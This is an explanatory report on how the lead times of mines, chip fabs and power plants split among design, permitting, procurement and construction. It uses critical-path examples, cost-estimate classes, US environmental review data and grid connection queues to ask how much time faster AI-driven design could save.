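# How the lead times of mines, chip fabs and power plants divide among design, approval, procurement and construction

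## The phases of a large industrial project and how a schedule is calculated

The lead time of an industrial project is the calendar time from a stated starting event, such as the first engineering study, to a finishing event, such as the first delivery of electricity. For a mine, a power plant or a computer chip factory (fab), it is usually years and sometimes decades. Part of that time is spent on design, and the rest on permits, manufacturing heavy equipment, construction and testing. How much sooner would a mine, fab or power plant start producing if design took no time?

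Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) ask how lead times divide among these phases because even if software designed and planned far faster than people, projects would still have to wait for everything else, which could limit how fast an automated economy grows. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce its own factories and machines. In that calculation, a two-year lag before new structures become useful lengthens the shortest doubling time from about ten and a half months to about seventeen.

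### From first study to full output

Companies use different names for the stages of a project, but most large plants pass through seven phases and one decision.

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end engineering | A business need, a site or mineral deposit, a choice of technologies | A scope of work, a preliminary design, a cost estimate and a plan for building | The owner's team, with engineering contractors |
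| Approval | The preliminary design and studies of the site | Permits, licences and, where the plant needs one, a grid connection agreement | Public authorities and grid operators; the owner's consultants write the applications |
| Final investment decision | The estimate, the permits, offers from contractors and lenders | The commitment of the main capital | The owner's board and its lenders |
| Detailed engineering | The front-end design and the equipment makers' data | The drawings, specifications and calculations for making the equipment and building the plant | Engineering contractors and equipment makers |
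| Procurement | Specifications and money | Equipment and materials at the site | Buyers for the owner or contractor, manufacturers, shippers |
| Site works | Drawings, permits, equipment and materials | A finished but untested plant | Construction contractors and craft labour (skilled site workers such as welders, pipefitters and electricians) |
| Commissioning | Finished systems, e.g. pumps, controls and power supply | A plant that can produce | The owner's operators, with contractors and the equipment makers' engineers |
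| Ramp-up | First output | Design output | The owner's operating staff |

Front-end engineering involves more than drawing. Merrow (2002), the founder of the project-benchmarking consultancy Independent Project Analysis, divides it into three stages in *The Elements of Project System Excellence*. The owner begins with the business objective and asks, among other things, whether it could meet the need without a project. The team then turns the chosen idea into a scope of work. The last stage is the execution plan, which sets out which contractors will do the work and on what terms, who will start up the plant, and how the builders will hand over each unit. Contractors can do much of this work, especially on the execution plan, but only the owner can decide what to build and why.

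Merrow found private companies weakest at defining the objective and next weakest at the execution plan. He thought cooperation between a company's own departments was the hardest thing to get right. This limits how much time faster design could save, because even if the drawings arrived in a week, the sales staff, the engineers and the future operators would still have to agree on what the plant is for. Merrow also traced almost all problems in the field to omissions at the front end. He made that claim in a talk without setting out the cases behind it, but if it is even roughly right, rushing the front end can add more time later than it saves.

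Design continues after the owner has committed the money. At the US Department of Energy, front-end planning ends when the department fixes the project's baseline for scope, cost and schedule. According to the National Academies, 20 to 30 percent of the design is complete by then. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes a new chemical plant for which DuPont authorised construction in the 1950s with about 30 percent of the design complete.

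The remaining design work normally runs alongside procurement and site works. Engineers finish the foundation drawings first, so that crews can pour concrete while other engineers are still laying out pipes and cables. Builders save time by starting construction before the design is complete, which they call fast-tracking. Buyers place orders as each specification is finished, and the equipment makers send back the weights, dimensions and connection points that the engineers need for the next drawings. Commissioning teams may test the electrical supply in one building while crews are still putting up another. Earlier in the project, the authorities often review applications while the front-end team refines the design. Before the final investment decision, some owners also order long-lead items, which are pieces of equipment that take so long to deliver that a late order would delay the whole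 plant.

The effect of instant design on the total lead time depends on which tasks must wait for which others. Adding up the phases and subtracting design would give the wrong answer because the phases overlap so much.

### The critical path

The standard calculation is the critical path method, which Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand and Walker of DuPont worked out in 1957. The planner lists every task, including deliveries, with its duration and the tasks that must finish before it can start. The planner then calculates the dates in two passes through the list. The US Government Accountability Office's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015), a manual for auditing the schedules of federal programmes, describes both passes.

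The forward pass starts at the beginning and finds the earliest month in which each task can end:

early finish = duration + the latest early finish among the tasks it waits for

The backward pass starts at the end of the project and finds the latest month in which each task can end without delaying the whole:

late finish = the earliest value of (late finish − duration) among the tasks that follow it

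A task's float is its late finish minus its early finish, which is how long the task can slip without delaying the project. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks, and in a simple network its tasks have no float.

An example of an invented plant with seven tasks shows how a schedule is calculated. The owner makes the final investment decision in month 30, when the permits arrive, and only then pays for detailed engineering and orders the main machine.

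| Task | Months | Waits for | Early finish | Late finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Front-end engineering | 12 | – | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| B. Permits | 18 | A | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C. Detailed engineering | 12 | B | 42 | 48 | 6 |
| D. Manufacture and delivery of the main machine | 36 | B | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| E. Site works | 18 | C | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| F. Installation of the machine | 6 | D and E | 72 | 72 | 0 |
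| G. Commissioning | 6 | F | 78 | 78 | 0 |

Installation needs both the building and the machine. The building is ready in month 60 and the machine arrives in month 66, so installation runs from month 66 to month 72. Site works can therefore end as late as month 66 without delaying installation. They take 18 months, so they can start as late as month 48, and detailed engineering can finish in month 48 instead of month 42. The two tasks share these six months of float, so if the engineers use them all, the site crews have none left.

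Suppose that better software cuts detailed engineering from twelve months to six. The site crews start six months earlier and finish in month 54, but then they wait a year for the machine, so the plant still starts producing in month 78.

If the manufacturer instead halves the machine's delivery time, from 36 months to 18, the machine arrives in month 48. The building is still not ready until month 60, so the plant starts producing in month 72. The 18-month cut brings production forward by only six months because the critical path has moved to detailed engineering and site works. Halving the time for detailed engineering would then save another six months, with production starting in month 66, although it would save no time if the machine still took 36 months to deliver.

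If both design tasks took no time, the original plant, with the slow machine, would begin production in month 66 instead of month 78. The two tasks last 24 months in total, but removing them saves only 12, all from front-end engineering, because no other task can start until it is finished. The durations are made up, and different ones would give a different saving.

In real projects the critical tasks can be a small minority. Kelley and Walker first tried the method on a $10 million DuPont plant, with a plan of 393 construction jobs, and found about 10 percent of the jobs critical. Seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, and DuPont's ordinary schedulers had overlooked three of those seven. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the authorised one at no extra cost. Cutting another two months would have added only 1 percent to the variable direct cost, because only the few critical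 jobs needed hurrying. DuPont did not use the team's schedules to run the project, so these savings were never realised. At DuPont's Louisville works, the method did cut the average maintenance shutdown from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better analysis of the work. Kelley and Walker were reporting on their own invention. Their plan for the new plant also covered construction only, so the 10 percent figure does not show how often design tasks are critical.

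The basic calculation treats every duration as known, although none is. GAO warns about points where many tasks must finish before the next can begin, because the chances of each finishing on time multiply. If five independent deliveries each have an 80 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is about 33 percent. Float is therefore useful even when it doesn't change the planned finish date. Halving the time spent on detailed engineering at the original plant saves no months if everything goes to plan, but it gives the site crews a year of slack instead of six months, which helps when site works run late.

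The schedule calculation also assumes that enough workers are available. In one case that Kelley and Walker describe, the schedule required 27 mechanics, but there were only eight. Rescheduling the work for eight mechanics lengthened the critical path by about 20 percent.

### Effort and elapsed time

The durations in such a network are calendar time, which can differ greatly from effort, the hours of work that people put into a task. In the simple case, duration equals effort divided by the number of people. GAO gives the example of a job that needs 16 hours of work. One person working eight-hour days finishes it in two days, two people finish it in one, and one person working half time finishes it in four. But a satellite's test in a vacuum chamber takes the same time however many engineers watch it, and complex tasks can take longer with more people because they must spend time coordinating.

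Concrete has to cure before the next crew can build on it, and working faster does not shorten that wait. In the discussion printed with the 1959 paper, Kelley pointed out that a builder can choose ordinary concrete, which has a long wait, or quick-setting concrete, which has a short one, but has no option in between. Designers could shorten some physical waits by choosing a different material or method.

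Office work also involves waiting. Suppose an engineer needs 200 hours to specify a large transformer, but the task takes 26 weeks because the engineer has to keep waiting for data from the manufacturer and comments from the owner. At 40 hours a week, the work takes five weeks and the waiting takes 21. Software that did the engineer's part ten times as fast would cut the five weeks to half a week, but the task would still take about 21.5 weeks, roughly one sixth less than before. Some of the waiting is for other people to do their own work, which similar software might also speed up. It would do much less to shorten a fixed public comment period or the wait in a manufacturer's order queue.

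So design's share of a project's working hours, or of its cost, is a poor guide to its share of the lead time.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The choice of starting and finishing events can change a quoted lead time several-fold. If the invented plant takes twelve months to ramp up after commissioning, its owner can truthfully report 90 months from first study to full output, 48 months from the final investment decision to first output, or 18 months of site works. The choice also affects how much time faster design appears to save. Instant design would take twelve months off the 90. It would take nothing off the 48, because the only design task in that period has float, and nothing off the 18, because the site works include no design task.

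Published figures differ in the same way. Ki-Sig Kang of the International Atomic Energy Agency, quoted in Power Technology, counts nuclear construction schedules from the first pour of structural concrete to grid connection, and puts the shortest at less than five years. According to Power Magazine, that pour often follows many years of work on electricity demand forecasts, feasibility studies, environmental assessments, and the choice of a reactor design and a form of contract. Kang's figure therefore excludes most of the front end and any ramp-up after grid connection.

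The figure usually given for a factory is its construction time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites 168 days for Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, against one to two years for most factories. Neither number includes the search for a site or the design work done before construction began. Kelley and Walker also started counting later than a first study, when 30 percent of the design was complete. If a mine's lead time is counted from the discovery of the ore and a fab's from groundbreaking, much of the difference between them comes from the choice of starting point.

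## The share of engineering design in cost, labour and time

The 24 months of design at the invented plant were an assumption, and real design work is harder to time.

### From a block diagram to construction drawings

The usual stages are concept, prefeasibility, feasibility and detailed engineering. Refiners and chemical companies often call the feasibility stage front-end engineering design. AACE International, an association of cost engineers, sorts cost estimates into five classes that roughly match these stages, with Class 5 the least precise. The table shows the classes for process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, from *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Christensen and Dysert, 2011).

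| Stage | Main products | Design complete | Class | Actual cost against estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Plant type, location and capacity; a block flow diagram | 0–2% | 5 | 20–50% below to 30–100% above |
| Prefeasibility | Process flow diagrams, an indicative layout, preliminary equipment lists | 1–15% | 4 | 15–30% below to 20–50% above |
| Feasibility, or front-end engineering design | Piping and instrumentation diagrams, a site plan, nearly complete equipment lists | 10–40% | 3 | 10–20% below to 10–30% above |
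| Detailed engineering, earlier part | Complete specifications, vendors' quotations, the final layout | 30–75% | 2 | 5–15% below to 5–20% above |
| Detailed engineering, later part | Nearly all drawings and calculations, commissioning plans | 65–100% | 1 | 3–10% below to 3–15% above |

These are the 2011 values; AACE International's *Cost Estimate Classification System* (2020) is a later revision.

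A block flow diagram is a simple drawing of boxes joined by arrows. A process flow diagram shows the main equipment and the streams between them, and a piping and instrumentation diagram adds the pipes, valves and instruments. According to the construction contractor McGough (2026), by the end of front-end design the engineers should have equipment datasheets, specifications, a plant model and approved diagrams, which is enough for contractors to bid on.

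Each accuracy range has a narrow and a wide version because accuracy depends on more than the drawings. For a plant with a Class 5 estimate of $1 billion, the narrow range runs from $800 million to $1.3 billion and the wide one from $500 million to $2 billion. The actual cost should fall inside the range about 80 percent of the time. According to AACE International's *Guide to Cost Estimate Classification Systems* (2022), the upper limit can be more than twice the published value for very complex projects or owners with weak project systems.

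According to the same guide, most prudent owners can commit the full capital at Class 3. Oil producers sometimes commit at Class 4 because they have to sign development agreements, and governments often wait for tenders at Class 2. Cho (2020), in *Using Industry Data to Make an Impact on Construction Practices*, puts design at about 25 to 30 percent complete when owners make this decision, close to the figures for DuPont and the Department of Energy in the previous section. Many published schedules start at this decision, with about 70 to 75 percent of the design still to be done.

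The percentages measure progress, and the effort needed to reach a given percentage varies widely. Engineers copying an existing plant can mark their changes on the old piping diagrams and reach Class 3 after a small part of the total engineering effort. A plant with new technology needs far more work to reach the same point. Some owners can therefore already cut design time sharply by building the same plant again.

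### What design costs and how many hours it takes

The best figures on cost cover front-end loading, the industry's term for defining a project before execution. *The Path to Better Site and Sustaining Capital Projects* (Marton, 2025) uses the database of Independent Project Analysis (IPA), Merrow's consultancy, to describe projects at existing plants, mostly upkeep and improvements. IPA grades how completely an owner has defined a project before execution, from "inadequate" to "best practical". Over the last five years, owners of projects in the top two grades spent about 8 to 9 percent of total installed cost on definition, while owners of the worse-defined projects spent about three percentage points less.

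In a brochure, the engineering firm SSOE puts front-end services lower, at 2 to 5 percent of installed value. The two figures may not cover the same costs, since an owner also pays its own staff to define a project. Small jobs at a working plant may also need more definition for their size than a large new plant does.

SSOE's range gives a rough estimate of the cost of detailed engineering. If 2 to 5 percent of installed cost pays for the first 25 to 30 percent of the design, and the rest costs the same per unit of progress, all engineering comes to about 7 to 20 percent of installed cost and detailed engineering to about 5 to 15 percent. This estimate is extrapolated from a brochure, and the assumption of equal cost is weak because a front-end team spends part of its budget comparing options that it later drops.

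Published figures for engineering's share of working hours are harder to find than figures for its share of cost. The two shares can differ widely because much of a plant's cost is equipment and materials. In a hypothetical $1 billion plant, the owner spends $100 million on engineering at $150 an hour and $300 million on site labour at $100 an hour. The engineers work about 670,000 hours and the site crews 3 million, so engineering is 10 percent of the plant's cost but 18 percent of the hours worked by the two groups. Including the hours worked in the equipment makers' factories would lower that 18 percent.

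Comparable shares for mines and nuclear plants are also scarce, and the process-plant figures may not apply to them. AACE International has a separate cost estimate classification for each industry. How well a mine project is defined depends on drilling and permitting data as well as drawings, and nuclear estimates have to allow for licensing and special rules on buying safety equipment.

Mishra (2025), in *4 Big Challenges for Project and Engineering Leaders to Solve*, reports IPA's finding that the time from the start of scoping to the final investment decision has grown by 15 percent since the pandemic, for projects of the same complexity. During execution, engineering on onshore industrial projects slips by about 50 percent on average, and a routine onshore project finishes three to six months late. If detailed engineering is planned to take twelve months, a 50 percent slip adds six months,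 which is the top of that range. Later tasks may therefore absorb part of the engineering delay on many projects, as the float at the invented plant would.

Mishra, who runs IPA, blames both problems mainly on a shortage of experienced people. Two thirds of the 25 industrial firms in a 2024 IPA study considered themselves understaffed. Owners in an IPA survey said engineering was late mainly because of the availability and inexperience of contractors' staff. Faster software could plausibly help by letting the few experienced engineers do more.

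### Thinking and waiting

The engineers' own work is calculation, drawing, checking and coordination between disciplines. If a process engineer enlarges a vessel, the structural engineer has to strengthen the frame under it and the piping engineer has to reroute the pipes around it. Each change can require others, and the team keeps revising until the drawings agree. Nearly all of this work is thinking, so much faster cognition could shorten it.

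Other inputs come from outside the design office. In Christensen and Dysert's checklist, a Class 5 estimate needs no soil and groundwater data, a Class 4 estimate needs preliminary data, and a Class 3 estimate needs the site's actual conditions. A crew has to drill at the site and a laboratory has to test the samples before the engineers can finish designing the foundations.

Mines need more tests of this kind. Under a Canadian government matrix that accompanies Christensen and Dysert's classes, the owner decides at the concept stage whether the process needs a pilot plant (a small trial version) and specifies a bulk ore sample for it. Some results should be ready for the prefeasibility study and all of them for the feasibility study. Better analysis might reduce the number of trials, but the ore for the remaining trials still has to go through the pilot plant.

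Approval adds another wait. Under Christensen and Dysert's definitions, a nearly finished drawing still counts as "preliminary" until the right people have reviewed and approved it. The owner then has to decide on the project as a whole. In 2024, according to Aditya Munshi in the same IPA newsletter as Marton, owners postponed about 30 percent of IPA's interviews to assess whether projects were ready for execution, some by a few weeks and some indefinitely. In some cases the front-end engineering was running late, which faster design could fix. In others the cost estimate was higher than expected or the project no longer made economic sense, and faster design would only have revealed this sooner.

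### A foundation that waits for its machine

In a sequence of dependent tasks, design work often alternates with waiting. For example, a large compressor stands on a concrete block, and structural engineers have to choose the block's dimensions so that the running machine does not make it resonate. To do this, they need the machine's weight, running speed, bolt positions and the forces it exerts on the foundation. These differ between makes, and a vendor may not certify them until it has an order and has done some of its own design.

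The durations below are invented.

| Step | Who does it | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the compressor | Project engineers | 4 |
| Prepare bids | Vendors | 8 |
| Compare bids, negotiate and place the order | Owner | 6 |
| Design the machine far enough to certify its loads | Chosen vendor | 12 |
| Design and check the foundation | Project engineers | 6 |

The chain takes 36 weeks, and the project engineers work for ten of them. If they worked ten times as fast, the chain would still take 27 weeks. If the vendor's twelve weeks were all design work and also shrank tenfold, it would take about 16 weeks, including 14 for bidding and negotiation.

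The AACE classes follow the same order. In the Canadian matrix, the team knows the type and capacity of a mine's equipment at the feasibility stage and chooses the make and model only afterwards. Christensen and Dysert first list vendors' quotations as a minimum input at Class 2. The civil and structural drawings are at best preliminary at Class 3 and are not all complete until Class 1.

An owner can avoid or shorten the wait. Its engineers can assume generous loads and have a larger block poured than the machine needs, at the risk of rework if the real loads are higher still. The owner can buy the model it used at its last plant, whose loads it already knows. It can also order the machine before the final investment decision, which brings the vendor's data forward, but it loses money if it then cancels the plant. Mishra reports that more owners now have to order this early because deliveries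 have become so slow.

Cho describes a workshop of 32 practitioners in which 11 of the 30 responses about schedule changes concerned procurement and materials, and nine concerned detailed design. Cho links the procurement problems to vendors, contracts, delivery dates and the equipment makers' own design work. These are recollections from a small group, and the count does not distinguish late equipment from late data, but it suggests that vendors delay projects at least as often as the projects' own designers do.

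### Whether better definition shortens the rest of the project

Faster design could also save time indirectly by letting owners finish more of the design before they commit capital. Merrow's claim about omissions at the front end implies that they might then meet fewer surprises on site.

Some studies have found that better-defined projects perform better on schedule. The US Department of Energy's guide to scoring project definition cites a 1996 report by Gibson and Dumont, in which industrial projects scoring above 800 on a 1,000-point scale did better than the rest by 13 percent on schedule and 19 percent on cost, measured against the estimates. The Construction Industry Institute's *Development of the Project Definition Rating Index for Small Industrial Projects* tested a similar score on 54 small projects and also found that schedule performance was better where definition was better.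 BIC Magazine's *FELs the foundation for project success* attributes a much larger figure to the institute, a schedule reduction of up to 39 percent, but this is a second-hand number in a trade magazine.

Newer research has focused on cost. Cho reports two scores for each of 32 completed industrial projects, worth $8.83 billion in total. The first measures how complete the front-end design was at the investment decision. The second, called accuracy, covers the people and conditions behind the design, including the leaders' experience, staff turnover and the time available.

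| Front-end design | Team and resources | Projects | Average final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complete | Stronger | 11 | 2% below budget |
| More complete | Weaker | 9 | 6% above budget |
| Less complete | Weaker | 12 | 22% above budget |

*A novel approach for measuring the accuracy of front end engineering design* (Gibson, El Asmar, Yussef and colleagues, 2023) finds that a high score for team and resources alone is associated with 20 percent less cost growth.

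Well-run owners may both plan better and build faster, in which case the correlation exaggerates what planning achieves. Marton's account supports this. The sites with the best front-end work lost their estimators, schedulers and construction managers at most half as often as other sites, and their project managers were much less likely to fill several roles at once. Such sites would probably build faster even with mediocre drawings. Cho's table has the same problem, because it contains no project with a strong team and an incomplete design, the group that would best separate the effect of the design from that of the team.

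In the table, among projects with weaker teams, those with more complete designs had 16 points less cost growth, so the team score cannot explain the whole gap. But this comparison covers only 21 projects. The researchers also chose the cutoffs between high and low scores by analysing the same projects' results, which tends to make the differences look larger than they would in a new sample.

These studies are also hard to interpret because they measure performance against a plan, and better definition changes the plan. Paul Barshop, writing in the same newsletter as Mishra, compares 12 low-carbon projects with 436 others of similar technical complexity from the same years. The 12 had poor definition on average and overran their execution schedules by 46 percent, while the others had fair definition and overran by 25 percent. Subsidy deadlines had also led the owners of the 12 to plan for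 14 percent less time than the industry average.

Barshop illustrates this with an industry average of 30 months. A low-carbon project planned to take 26 months overruns by 46 percent and takes about 38, which he describes as seven to eight months longer than average. But ordinary projects also overran, and one planned to take 30 months takes 37.5 if it overruns by 25 percent. On these figures, the poorly defined low-carbon projects took almost exactly as long as the better-defined ordinary ones, and nearly all of the difference in overrun came from the shorter plan. The 13 percent that DOE cites may partly reflect the same effect, since a team that knows its scope is less likely to promise a date it cannot meet.

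Better definition probably does save some construction time, though likely less than 13 percent. Barshop writes that the low-carbon projects typically went wrong when engineers found, as the design progressed, that they had underestimated the scope. The extra engineering and purchasing then delayed construction. Finding the missing scope earlier would have helped any owner, well run or not.

Few owners get this benefit today. Only 13 percent of the projects at existing plants that Marton describes began execution with definition in the top two grades, and 58 percent had poor or inadequate definition. Mishra says companies often schedule large strategic projects backwards from a fixed end date, so execution has to start even if definition is incomplete. Faster design could let such a company finish more of the drawings by the same start date, but the company would still lack the vendors' data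 for any machine it had not yet ordered.

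## Environmental review, permits and grid connection

The hypothetical plant's permits took 18 months, all on the critical path. A real project may need decisions from several federal agencies, a state, a county and the grid operator, but most published figures cover only the federal environmental review.

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires that review. Before a federal agency issues a permit, lends money or grants a right of way across public land, it must study how the project would affect the environment. It may then approve the project even if the study finds harm. Routine actions fall under a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks. If the effects are probably minor or of unknown size, the agency writes an environmental assessment, for which the law allows one year. A project likely to have significant effects needs an environmental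 impact statement (EIS), for which the limit is two years.

Few energy projects need an EIS. Agencies used categorical exclusions for 91 percent of the roughly 32,000 energy-related reviews analysed in *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a report for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit group that promotes low-carbon energy. The reviews come from NEPATEC 2.0, a collection assembled by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. About 98 percent of them belong to the Department of Energy and the Bureau of Land Management, so the 91 percent figure is weak evidence about the Army Corps of Engineers or the Forest Service. A small research grant and a large solar farm also count as one action each. A big mine or a long power line on federal land is likely to need more than a categorical exclusion.

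### From notice of intent to lawsuit

| Step | What happens | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The developer designs the project, gathers data and applies | Design, surveys and talks with the agency |
| Notice of intent | The agency announces the EIS in the Federal Register | The agency's readiness to start |
| Scoping | The public and other agencies propose effects and alternatives to study | Negotiation |
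| Field surveys | Biologists, archaeologists and hydrologists examine the site | The seasons |
| Draft statement | The agency and its consultants compare the project with alternatives | Writing, then negotiation with other agencies |
| Public comment | Anyone may object or add evidence | Law, usually at least 45 days |
| Final statement | The agency answers the comments and revises the text | Writing and negotiation |
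| Record of decision | The agency approves or rejects the project and sets conditions | Law (until 2025, a wait of at least 30 days), then the agency's own deliberation |
| Litigation | Opponents ask a court to overturn the approval | The courts |

Biologists have to look for a rare plant while it is flowering and count nesting birds in the breeding season. If a developer settles its route in June and the plant flowers in May, the biologists have to wait eleven months to survey it. Faster design can save most of a year if it lets biologists reach the site before the season ends, but otherwise it may save nothing.

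Environmental impact statements also take a lot of work to write. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* cites a median length of 447 pages for final statements, although some of the earliest had fewer than ten. The centre attributes much of the growth to the risk of litigation, since a longer analysis leaves fewer omissions for opponents to challenge in court. AI tools could draft and check the text faster, but the agencies would still have to agree on the conclusions.

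### How long the statements take

The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, has published the best government-wide figures. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements, timed from notice of intent to final statement.

| Year of final statement | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, years | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
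| Finished within two years | 24% | 30% | 39% | 41% | 33% | 41% |

Over the whole period from 2010, agencies finished 542 statements within two years, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. These few slow reviews pull the mean well above the median, and campaigners for reform tend to quote the mean. ACEC's *Permitting Reform to Deliver Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a brief from the engineering firms' trade association, gives an average of more than 4.5 years. That matches the council's mean time to the record of decision for 2010–2018. For 2021–2024 the council's mean was 3.8 years and its median 2.5.

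The council did not separate the statements by sector. In the NEPATEC documents, Zapatka and Landau found a median of 21 months for solar projects with an EIS, compared with 33 months for all low-carbon energy projects, a group that includes nuclear plants and transmission lines. Statements that built on an earlier study of a whole region or programme took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. The samples are small, and the 593 days exclude the time spent on the earlier study.

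These figures don't show how much of a review is spent on writing. Suppose an EIS takes 26 months, the 2024 median, with a hypothetical breakdown of two months for scoping, twelve for surveys, four for drafting, three for other agencies' comments, two for public comment and three for answers and revisions. If the drafting, answers and revisions took no time, the review would still last 19 months. Writing would take up a larger share of the review if the developer had already done the surveys.

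### What the published figures leave out

Developers often start surveys and talks with agencies long before the notice of intent, and the council's data don't include that time. A deadline that starts with the notice may also lead agencies to publish the notice later, which would reduce the measured time without shortening the developer's wait.

The medians in the table also exclude the time between the final statement and the record of decision. The rules required a wait of only 30 days, but the Council on Environmental Quality found a median gap of 2.8 months and a mean of 5.3. It concluded that something other than its own rules was slowing these decisions. The medians do include pauses, some of them caused by the developer. If a company loses its main customer and asks the agency to stop work for a year, that year counts as review time.

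The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) explains that a project with federal approval may still need state and local permits, and that nuclear reactors need a separate licence. Opponents can also sue over the federal approval. The service estimates that they have sued over fewer than 1 percent of the actions subject to NEPA, but about 95 percent of those actions were categorical exclusions, so the estimate doesn't show how often large mines or pipelines are challenged. Courts have generally allowed six years to file suit where no other statute sets a shorter limit. Lenders may hesitate to finance a project while a court could still cancel its permit.

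### Deadlines, courts and the new law of 2026

In June 2023, Congress limited environmental impact statements to two years and environmental assessments to one. An agency can extend these deadlines after consulting the developer, and only the developer can sue to enforce them. The mining company Signal Peak Energy sued in February 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court found the claim premature because the agency could still meet or extend the deadline. The agency finished the statement in June 2025.

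The fall in the median to 2.2 years in 2024 is poor evidence that the deadline works. Most of the improvement since 2019 had come by 2021, and the share of statements finished within two years was no higher in 2024 than in 2022. Most statements finished in 2024 had started before the deadline existed. The council's figures cover only finished statements, so a slow review doesn't affect them until it ends.

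In June 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) told Congress that agencies had reported missing the deadline for 153 assessments and only two statements. Agencies volunteered these reports, and even a statement started when the law took effect would only just have reached its limit. Some of the reasons given for delays had little to do with writing the documents. The council's appendix records, for example, that the Energy Department held back an assessment of gas exports until it had finished a separate study of them.

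The 2023 law also limited an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. The median EIS for energy projects fell from 260 pages to 212, but 35 percent still exceeded 300, according to Zapatka and Landau.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how far and how deeply an environmental review should go. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a proposed railway in Utah. A lower court had overturned the railway's approval, partly because the agency had not examined enough of the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. The ruling should give agencies another reason to write less, since they have less need to guard against lawsuits. But an EIS that started just after the ruling and took the 2024 median time would not finish until the summer of 2027, so durations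 cannot yet show much of an effect.

The administration has tried to finish reviews much faster than the statute requires. Since July 2025, developers have been able to pay 125 percent of a review's cost for a one-year deadline on the environmental impact statement (EIS), according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026). E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* describes an Interior Department plan to finish these statements within a month, and an assessment that the department approved after 14 days. A survey season lasts longer than 14 days, so that review must have relied on existing data.

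Congress then rewrote the process more broadly in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed in December 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* lists the act's main changes. In most cases, agencies will have 120 days after a review to decide on the project, and opponents will have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, can approve some lines when state permitting stalls.

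National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026) describes the bill as introduced, before the Senate amended it. That version gave agencies 60 days to check that an application was complete and another 60 to decide what level of review it needed. Even if agencies met every deadline, a developer could wait 32 months: four for the notice of intent, 24 for the environmental impact statement and four for the last federal permits. That version also required courts to leave most approvals in force while agencies corrected a flawed review, which would matter more to a lender than a few months saved on drafting.

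The European Union also relies on deadlines. Its 2018 renewable energy directive set a two-year limit on permitting for most new power plants, yet in 2022 the European Commission reported that some wind farms were waiting up to nine years. A 2023 revision cut the limit to one year for onshore projects in areas that governments have selected in advance as suitable. For mines that the EU designates as strategic, the Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 allows 27 months, excluding the time the developer spends preparing its environmental report. The American figures leave out some of the same work.

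### SunZia, a transmission line

Long transmission lines are among the slowest projects to approve because they cross many owners' land and more than one jurisdiction. SunZia is a 550-mile line designed to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2008 | The developer applies to the Bureau of Land Management for a right of way |
| May 2009 | Notice of intent |
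| May 2012 | Draft statement |
| June 2013 | Final statement |
| January 2015 | Record of decision |
| September 2018 | New Mexico's regulators reject the proposed route |
| June 2021 | Notice of intent for a second statement, after a change of route |
| February 2023 | Second final statement |
| May 2023 | Second record of decision |
| September 2023 | Construction begins |
| January 2024 | Tribes and conservation groups sue |

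Construction began 15 years after the developer applied. The first review took just over four years and the second 20 months, both measured from notice to final statement. Together they took up less than two fifths of the 15 years.

A dispute with the Defense Department took up most of the 19 months between the first final statement and the decision. The department feared that the line would interfere with tests at White Sands Missile Range, and the developer eventually agreed to bury parts of it. After the federal approval, the developer spent more than six years seeking state permits, customers and money before construction began. The lawsuit came too late to delay the start, and the trial judge refused to halt the work. An appeals court revived the case in 2025, after crews had built much of the line.

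Much faster writing could have shortened the two reviews, but it would have helped less with the missile range and the objections in New Mexico. A developer that could compare many more routes in 2008 might have found one that avoided both.

### The queue for a grid connection

A power plant also needs permission to connect to the grid. The developer sends a request to the grid operator, which simulates the grid with the new plant attached, finds the lines and transformers that would overload, and assigns the developer a share of the cost of upgrading them. Many developers find the bill too high and withdraw. The operator may then have to repeat the study for the remaining applicants, because their shares have changed. This can lead to more withdrawals.

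Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual report *Queued Up* tracks requests to connect to the US grid. At the end of 2024, about 2,300 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting in queues, more than the capacity of all the country's existing power plants. Of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2019, developers had withdrawn 77 percent and put only 13 percent into operation. The previous edition found that the typical plant completed in 2023 began commercial operation nearly five years after its connection request, compared with less than two years for plants completed in 2008. These times include the developer's own permitting, financing and construction.

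In 2023 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered grid operators to study connection requests in groups, demand larger deposits and finish each group's study within 150 days or pay a penalty. Better software could speed up the simulations used in these studies, but it would not eliminate repeated studies, disputes over cost or the wait for grid upgrades, which need transformers and site crews. If software also made applications cheaper to prepare, developers might submit more speculative ones, and the queue could grow.

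### Whether review causes the delay

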